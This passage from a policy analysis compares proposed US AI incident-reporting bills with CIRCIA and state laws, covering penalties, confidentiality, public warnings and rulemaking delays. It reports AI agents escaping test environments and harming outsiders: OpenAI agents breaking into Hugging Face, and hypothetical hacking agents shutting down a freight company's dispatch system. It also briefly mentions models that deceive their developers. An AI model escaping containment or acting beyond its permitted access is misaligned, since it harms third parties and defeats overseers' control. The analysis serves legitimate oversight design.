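State attorneys general who opted in would also hold copies, and the bill doesn't exempt those copies from state public records laws. Developers would have good reason to worry that a report the federal government kept confidential might become public through a state.

The maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act is $1 million per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. The U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general would have to sue to collect it. The reporting section gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security no subpoena power, but after an incident the Under Secretary could order a new outside assessment of a developer in the largest tier.

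If a developer learns enough on 31 August to report an incident but doesn't report it until 10 September, it would be seven days late under the FRONTIER Act and could owe about $7 million. Under Moran's bill, it would be three days late and could owe about $6 million. The report would still be on time in California, and CIRCIA has no fines.

A large company might be able to afford even a long delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report that was 30 days late could cost $30 million, which is at most 0.6 percent of the three-year revenue that puts a developer in the bill's top tier. An injunction or the embarrassment of a public lawsuit might worry such a company more.

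California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but its reporting section doesn't bar their use in court. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### A report that reveals negligence

Suppose a developer is about to test how well its AI agents can hack. On 1 March an engineer emails her manager to warn that the closed test environment still has a working internet connection. The manager postpones the repair so the test can start on time. On 4 March the agents get out and shut down a freight company's dispatch system, costing the company $20 million. On 5 March the developer works out what happened, and on 7 March it sends the Commerce Department a report that includes the engineer's warning.

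The table shows what people could do with the report and the email. The CIRCIA column shows what they could do if Congress gave AI developers the same protections.

| Use | CIRCIA's protections | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials warn other developers about the same mistake | Yes, without naming the developer | Yes, to prevent a danger to the public | Probably, though the bill doesn't mention warnings |
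| A journalist gets the report through a FOIA request | No | No | Depends on FOIA's general exemptions |
| The freight company uses the report in a lawsuit | No | No | Possibly |
| The freight company demands the engineer's email and uses it in a lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A regulator relies on the report to punish unsafe testing | No | No | Possibly, if another law prohibits the conduct |
| The government uses the report to show that the developer reported late | CIRCIA has no fine for this | Yes | Yes |

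The protections would probably do little to weaken the freight company's case in court. The email is better evidence than the developer's later account of it, and the company could demand the email under all three approaches. But the company can't sue until it knows whose agents attacked it, so a duty to notify victims would help it more than the right to quote the report.

The regulator's position is harder to work out if an official reads the report and then uses the regulator's ordinary powers to demand the email. The developer would argue that the regulator knew to ask only because of the report. The regulator would answer that the email existed before the report and came from a separate demand. CIRCIA's word "solely" favors the regulator somewhat. Moran's bill refers to information obtained "independently of the report", which could support either side.

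How far the protection extends could decide whether it is reasonable. If it covered everything officials found by following up on a report, a developer could shield its own misconduct from a regulator by reporting it first. If it covered only the document, lawyers would warn developers that every sentence might lead to a demand for records. Congress should at least choose between these readings, because otherwise companies will have to guess when they write their first reports.

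### Candor and misconduct

The argument for protecting reports is that officials need information that companies would rather not write down. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had adequately secured the test environment, how long it took to detect the breach, and whether similar incidents should have warned it of the risk. Other developers could learn a lot from honest answers, but a lawyer suing OpenAI could also use them against the company.

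Protection matters most for information that the law doesn't require. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws require so little that a developer could comply without mentioning the engineer's warning. A lawyer who knew the report might be used in court would probably leave the warning out.

Critics can reply that protection also helps companies that behaved badly. The developer in the example ignored a specific warning, and its decision harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. If regulators can't act on the report, the government may know more than the public about the developer's conduct without the public benefiting from that knowledge.

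Cyber reporting offers little evidence on which effect is larger. CISA observed in its 2024 proposal that many incidents went unreported and that other reports contained too little technical information to help prevent further attacks. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason, but companies may also have had no duty to report or not known whom to tell. The observation therefore shows that officials lacked information, but not that legal protection would have produced it.

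OpenAI published a technical report within six weeks of the Hugging Face breach, which is some evidence that companies will disclose embarrassing facts without special protection. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had less to lose by explaining it than a developer whose incident was still secret.

Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A mandatory duty reduces this disadvantage. It also weakens the case for generous protection, because Congress doesn't need to offer as much for reports it can require.

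CIRCIA's ban on regulatory use of reports makes sense for a hospital that someone else attacked. It is harder to justify for a developer whose own system caused the harm, because a regulator may need to change how that developer runs its tests. The other protections are easier to justify for AI developers. Publishing a description of a broken safeguard could help attackers, whoever was at fault. Preserving privilege does the public almost no harm. Keeping the report out of court is tolerable as long as the underlying emails and logs remain available.

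A reasonable AI law could therefore keep all of CIRCIA's protections except the ban on regulatory use. If Congress wanted to keep some version of that ban to encourage candor, it could protect only developers that reported truthfully and on time, and exclude reckless conduct. The developer in the freight example might lose this protection because its manager knew about the open connection.

Moran's exception for preventing danger might already allow some of this. An order to disconnect the test environment would prevent a risk to the public, but it would also regulate the developer. The bill doesn't specify whether an order that does both is allowed.

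### Warnings and public summaries

Confidential reports can still lead to public warnings, and CIRCIA requires CISA to issue anonymized ones. CISA must also develop principles for when and how to share information about vulnerabilities, because announcing a flaw before anyone can fix it may help attackers.

Some evidence suggests that these warnings work. CISA cites research by the cybersecurity company Bitsight, which found that organizations were about 4.7 times as likely to fix a flaw rapidly if CISA had issued an alert or advisory about it. Some of the difference may come from CISA choosing flaws that organizations would have treated as urgent anyway. Even so, a Marsh McLennan analysis of insurance claims found that prompt software updates were among the least widely used defenses, despite being among the most effective.

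A similar warning would have been possible after the Hugging Face breach. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability. Other users of that software needed to know about the flaw, but not who had found it or what OpenAI was testing. Arnold and Llerena want the government to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

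Neither House bill expressly gives the Commerce Department the job of issuing warnings. Moran's exception for preventing danger would probably permit a warning. A cautious official might worry that even an anonymous warning conflicted with the FRONTIER Act's need-to-know limit. One sentence requiring the Under Secretary to issue warnings would settle the matter. Some warnings would still be less useful than a cyber alert, because developers may have no ready fix for a model that deceives them.

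Public summaries of AI incidents are also harder to anonymize. CIRCIA would cover so many organizations that CISA could describe an attack on "a hospital" without identifying anyone. There are only a few dozen frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one had reported a new kind of failure. An agency that was strict about anonymity might publish little more than the number of incidents.

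The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse. The Under Secretary would send Congress and the President an anonymized summary every year, starting by 1 January 2028. The summary would have to leave out anything that compromised a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could rule out explaining how a safeguard failed. CIRCIA requires public findings every quarter, whereas Moran's bill doesn't require a public summary.

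A better summary would be published after the reporting developer had time to fix the failure, and would describe it in enough detail for other developers to check their own systems. There would be little reason to hide the name of a company that had already acknowledged an incident, as OpenAI did. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of competing developers, contributed useful analysis of the Hugging Face breach. That analysis required more detail than a table of annual totals would provide.

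### Legislatures and other governments

Legislators can receive more detail than the public. Under Moran's bill, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders of a report involving an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The ten include the party leaders in each chamber and the chairs of six committees, but not the committees' senior minority members. The Secretary would also have 30 days to tell them about each supplemental report. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to tell them about a less urgent first report, so they might never hear about the incident if no supplemental report follows.

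CIRCIA requires CISA to tell Congress each month how many reports it received, what trends it found and how the government is known to have used the information. This requirement is worth copying for AI incidents because knowing how the information was used would help legislators see whether the reports were leading to warnings or just accumulating.

Some state laws make sharing harder. Arnold and Llerena criticize restrictions on what states can do with developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. They argue that these assessments, which may reveal a dangerous capability before any incident occurs, are much less useful if they are "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

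California's law has a similar weakness. It lets state officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't cover summaries of internal risks. Keeping those summaries secret is easier to justify because they may describe unreleased models, but the state could still share them with a small number of federal specialists under strict conditions.

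Arnold and Llerena also recommend sharing selected information with close allies. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission and EU member countries to exchange confidential information with other governments that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn about incidents that developers reported only in Europe. Britain's AI Security Institute could help them interpret technical findings.

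The reporting provisions of the two House bills don't mention allied governments. Congress could authorize the Commerce Department to share reports with those governments if they agree to keep the reports confidential and respect American limits on their use. Without those terms, a report protected in an American court might be available to the developer's opponents in a foreign one. For an urgent danger, such as an AI agent inside another country's health system, officials could send a short technical warning immediately and negotiate access to the full report later.

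## Writing the rule and running the reporting office

CIRCIA's protections and penalties have not yet applied to any mandatory report, because CISA hasn't finished the rule that would require reporting. An AI law could stall in the same way.

### How the CIRCIA rule fell behind

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2022 | President Biden signed CIRCIA |
| 4 April 2024 | CISA published the proposed rule |
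| 3 July 2024 | Public comments closed |
| 4 October 2025 | The legal deadline for the final rule passed |
| 9 March–2 April 2026 | CISA had planned town halls but postponed them because its parent department had no funding |
| May 2026 | CISA's second target passed |
| 15–18 June 2026 | CISA held the town halls |
| September 2026 | CISA's third target passed |
| 1 October 2026 | CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review |

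The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) was still reviewing the rule on 11 November, the last date for which MeriTalk (2026) gives its status. Fein and colleagues note that the review can take up to 90 days, which would extend it to 30 December. The White House has often cleared final rules within a few weeks, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. Companies can ask to meet officials during the review, so they have one more chance to seek changes.

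The government hasn't released the text, so outsiders don't know how far CISA has narrowed its proposal. The reporting duty may not start as soon as the rule is published. When CISA was aiming to publish in May 2026, Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) predicted that the rule would take effect some time after that.

### Why it took so long

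The proposal would cover some 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, and this breadth made the work hard from the start. Almost every industry had a reason to object, and CISA received hundreds of comments. Lauren Boas Hayes, who ran the CIRCIA program until January 2025, said in CyberScoop's *CISA is facing a tight CIRCIA deadline* (2025) that CISA still had to settle hundreds of policy questions, revise a 450-page regulation, coordinate the changes with other agencies and get White House approval.

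Some objections also suggest that companies misunderstood the proposal. At a June 2026 town hall, Tim Pospisil, chief security officer of Nebraska Public Power District, worried about having to report "every time some foreign entity tickles our firewall", even with a simple ping, according to CyberScoop's *Industry’s message on CIRCIA* (2026). The proposal wouldn't require that, because it covers only incidents that have caused substantial harm. Short, prominent guidance in 2024 might have settled this worry.

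Weak harmonization with other agencies' rules was another cause of the delay. When CISA postponed the rule in September 2025, it said the extra time would let it work on improving this, according to CyberScoop's *CISA pushes final cyber incident reporting rule to May 2026* (2025).

But other federal work on aligning cyber rules had largely stopped by then. GAO found that officials had paused harmonization work under a 2024 presidential memorandum after a March 2025 executive order called for a review of infrastructure policy. That review was still going on in June 2026. A separate forum of cybersecurity regulators had been inactive since late 2024. CISA could still work on its rule, but with less help from the agencies whose rules it was supposed to fit.

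The change of administration in January 2025 seems to have delayed the rule by several months. Boas Hayes wrote that CISA had intended to meet the October deadline but had said nothing publicly about its progress since January. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, accused the administration of having "burned seven months doing nothing". Both had reasons to blame the new leadership, since Boas Hayes had run the program before it arrived and Thompson belongs to the other party. The committee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, supported the delay as long as CISA used it to hear from companies.

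CISA has also gone without a Senate-confirmed director for much of this period. Boas Hayes thought the agency would struggle to make the major policy decisions without one. In November 2026, senators questioned a new nominee, Michael LoSapio, about proposed cuts to CISA's budget and staff, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The White House was also replacing National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who had promised two months earlier that the rule would harmonize reporting.

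A CISA spokesperson blamed funding gaps, telling CyberScoop that several had affected the agency's ability to work on the rule. The 2026 lapse furloughed about two-thirds of CISA's 2,540 employees and halted most of its policy and regulatory work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Stalls Compliance Plans for Cyber Breach Reporting Rule*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that CISA warned at the time that the lapse would probably delay the rule.

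The 2026 lapse could explain much of CISA's second delay, but not the first, longer one. By early September 2025, months before the lapse, CISA had already moved its target from October 2025 to May 2026. The lapse then postponed the town halls, the last of which took place 11 weeks later than planned, and the target moved another four months, from May to September.

No public record shows how many months each cause added to the delay. Most likely, a very broad rule left CISA with hundreds of decisions to make, and the agency then lacked the leaders, staff and money to make them quickly. An AI law would cover far fewer companies, so its rule should draw fewer public comments, but an election, a vacant post or a government shutdown could delay it just as easily.

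### Whether CISA can handle the reports

The proposal's estimated $1.4 billion cost to industry comes to about $6,650 for each of the 210,525 reports that CISA expected. CISA would receive an average of 52 reports a day, and probably far more during a widespread attack.

Boas Hayes wrote that employees had prepared for this by using CIRCIA money from Congress to build new tools and expand help for victims. But the program wasn't fully funded and had no division of its own, which she warned made it hard to keep the money for CIRCIA's new requirements.

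One industry source later told CyberScoop that massive staff cuts had helped delay the rule. The cuts could also leave fewer people to read the reports and forward them by hand, though CISA hasn't published how many analysts it needs or has.

DHS said the 2026 funding lapse prevented CISA from actively monitoring threats to critical infrastructure. If the CIRCIA rule had been in effect then, companies would still have had 72 hours to send their reports, but CISA might have had few people to turn them into warnings. In its report on the 2027 DHS spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee urged CISA to finish the delayed rule promptly.

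### What an agency can do without a rule

CISA has improved its voluntary reporting while the mandatory rule is pending. The form it released on 9 November 2026 asks whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The reporting portal shows each organization only the questions that fit its situation. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) had already described this design. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an existing federal program can protect what companies submit from public disclosure.

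CISA could make these improvements without a final rule under CIRCIA. In the 2024 notice, it treated the form as separate from its work on CIRCIA. When it announced the new version, it didn't mention the law or say whether the mandatory system would use the same questions. DHS also made progress on the parts of CIRCIA that bound the government rather than companies. GAO found that by July 2024 DHS had carried out all 13 requirements due by that March.

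An AI office could do as much preparation early. CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center, could draft a form, agree on common terms with developers and practice handling reports before Congress passes anything. Even a voluntary form takes time, because federal agencies normally need approval before putting the same questions to ten or more companies. CISA's 2024 notice was part of getting that approval. An AI bill could exempt the first notice from the approval process.

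The new questionnaire is voluntary, so organizations can ignore it, apart from federal civilian agencies, which must already report to CISA. A developer that has discovered an embarrassing failure inside its own systems would have a strong reason not to report it. The questionnaire would still be useful to victims and to developers that want help.

### What the AI bills would leave in force

The table shows which reporting duties would take effect through the text of each law or bill alone, and which need a regulation or a working office.

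| Law or bill | Binds without a further rule | Waits for a rule or an office |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Much of the government's own preparation | All mandatory reports from companies |
| State AI laws, once in effect | Incident reports to state offices | Any extra contents that New York requires |
| FRONTIER Act | 24-hour report to law enforcement of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72-hour reports to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and access for state attorneys general |
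| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | No reports from developers | All reports from developers |

Representative Moran's bill gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide whom it covers, and the FRONTIER Act gives its new office 180 days for each of three sets of rules.

An agency would struggle to write a contested regulation in 180 days by the usual process. CISA's comment period on its proposal lasted 90 days, and a White House review can take another 90. Together, those steps would leave no time to write a proposal or read the comments. A shorter comment period or a quick review would help, but neither is certain.

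Suppose Congress passes one of these bills on 1 March 2027, so that the 180 days end on 28 August. CIRCIA's delay can be applied to that date in three ways:

- If the rules overran in proportion to CIRCIA's, they would arrive in late October 2027. CISA had about three and a half years and had used roughly 30 percent more by 11 November 2026.
- If they were late by the same 13 months, they would arrive in late September 2028.
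- If they took as long in total as CIRCIA's had by 11 November 2026, they would arrive in late October 2031.

All of these dates would be later if they included the weeks since then. The middle date is probably the most useful for planning, because a change of leadership or a funding lapse takes about as long whatever the agency's deadline. The last date would require a dispute over AI reporting as broad as the one over CIRCIA, which seems unlikely with only a few dozen developers.

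Under the middle assumption, a developer that discovered in June 2028 that its model's weights had been stolen wouldn't have to tell the federal government under either bill, unless the theft put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In that case, the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to call a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The police might be the only officials who heard about the theft, and the bill would already have displaced the state reporting duties.

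Moran's bill is more likely to face delays because the Secretary would have to set thresholds based on what models can do. Developers would have strong views about those thresholds, and some of the capabilities have no agreed tests. The FRONTIER Act leaves less to dispute, though its office would be new.

### Ways to avoid the same delay

Besides putting the main definitions in the statute, a bill needs a fixed start date and an existing body to receive reports. The FRONTIER Act includes the definitions but could still leave developers waiting for an office to open. Congress could, for example, require developers to report to CAISI from 90 days after enactment until the Under Secretary's office is ready. California's law took effect on a similar timetable, 94 days after Governor Newsom signed it.

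Moran's bill could use a default in the same way. Until the Secretary set capability thresholds, it could cover every developer that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the figure in the FRONTIER Act. This would miss dangerous smaller models and cover some harmless large ones. Those errors are acceptable in a temporary rule because without it there would be no reports.

The main objection to a fixed date is that reports might arrive before anyone is ready. A developer might send details of a broken safeguard to an ordinary mailbox that nobody checks at weekends. An office can avoid the worst of this with a telephone line that someone always answers, a secure way to send files and a short list of staff at other agencies to call. It can start taking half-page notices before its portal is finished.

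Interim guidance would help with unclear cases. Within a few weeks, officials could publish ten examples of reportable events and ten of events that aren't reportable, and revise them as reports came in. Guidance normally can't create new duties, so it would work only alongside a definition in the statute. Congress could also protect developers that relied on the examples in good faith, so that their lawyers would be less likely to report everything just in case.

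If officials needed binding details quickly, Congress could authorize an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments for a later revision. Companies would have less say at first, but their comments would draw on experience with the system rather than guesses about how a proposal might work.

CISA may be moving toward a similar approach. One industry source told CyberScoop that the agency seemed likely to start with a narrower rule and build on it later. But the expansion might never happen, because companies would oppose it and officials would have other work. An AI bill could reduce this risk by requiring a review of the list of reportable events after two years, based on what developers had reported and which incidents officials had learned about from other sources.

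Dedicated funding is also necessary, and how Congress provides it may matter as much as the amount. CIRCIA received substantial funding but had no division that could retain it. An AI reporting office should have its own budget line and funds that remain available for several years, so that a funding lapse doesn't close it. Congress could also require by law that the office keep receiving urgent reports and issuing warnings during a shutdown.

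The office could be fairly small. If 30 developers each had one incident a month, as in the earlier example, it would receive about one first notice a day, compared with CISA's 52 reports of all kinds. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes at least five employees, once leave is counted. The office would also need engineers who understand frontier models, and they would be much harder to hire because developers pay far more than the government.

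### What happens when a report arrives

Suppose a developer reports at 11 p.m. on a Friday that one of its AI agents has left a test environment and may have entered a water company's network. The official on duty must first confirm the report is real by calling back a number the developer registered in advance. The official then asks whether the agent is still running, what it can reach and whether the water company knows. If the danger is continuing, the official calls the water company and CISA that night and asks the developer to keep every log.

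The reporting office should ask the developer to preserve its logs immediately, even on a weekend, because routine deletion could destroy them within days. An investigator of a cyberattack can often examine the victim's computers, but much of the evidence about an AI agent's behavior is in records that only the developer holds. CIRCIA requires companies to preserve relevant data, and an AI law should do the same from the moment the reporting clock starts.

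By the next day, the office should have decided how serious the incident is. A faulty safeguard that the developer has already fixed may need only a record and perhaps a question or two, while an AI agent inside someone else's network needs a team. The office should decide using a few plain criteria, such as whether the danger continues, whether anyone outside the developer is affected and whether other developers could have the same problem. This is better than having an official estimate the chance of a catastrophe at short notice, since the estimate will probably be wrong.

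A report from a victim needs a different first step, because the victim may not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI discovered its own role. When the announcement came out, a national office could have called every frontier developer and asked each to check its records. With a few dozen companies to call, two people could do this in an afternoon. The calls might have shortened that delay, and Hugging Face had no authority to do this itself.

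Officials then have to compare the new report with earlier ones. Two developers might describe the same weakness in a popular testing tool in different words. With about 360 first notices a year, an experienced analyst could remember most of them, so the office would depend less on standard vocabulary and automated matching than CISA does, and more on keeping that analyst.

Serious incidents also need an investigation that doesn't rely only on the developer's account. METR's analysis of the Hugging Face breach showed that outside specialists can carry one out. A government office would need a legal right to the developer's records. Moran's bill provides that right, but the FRONTIER Act's reporting section doesn't.

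Aviation and nuclear power offer two ways to organize rule-writing and incident handling. After an aircraft accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and recommends changes, but it can't fine an airline or rewrite the rules, as the Federal Aviation Administration can. This gives investigators some distance from punishment, which may make people more willing to talk to them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission both regulates reactors and receives reports about them. It keeps its own inspectors at the plants, so they already know the equipment when something goes wrong.

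An AI office could borrow from both. It could separate the staff who investigate from those who seek penalties. The outside organizations that would assess the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act could check a report much sooner than an official new to the developer. Their independence would need protection, because they might be investigating a problem their own assessments had missed.

The comparison with air crash investigation has limits. Investigators can usually see that an aircraft has crashed, and they can collect the wreckage. An AI incident may be invisible from outside, and other copies of the same model may still be serving millions of customers during the investigation, so the office can't spend a year finding the cause before giving advice. It might have to tell developers on the second day to turn off a tool, and admit on the tenth that the tool was harmless.

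After an investigation, someone has to check whether the developer fixed the problem and whether other developers acted on the warning. This is easy to neglect. GAO found that by May 2026, DHS had still not reported what it had done about the eight recommendations it published in September 2023. An AI office could avoid this by giving each recommendation a named recipient and a date, and asking for a written answer then.
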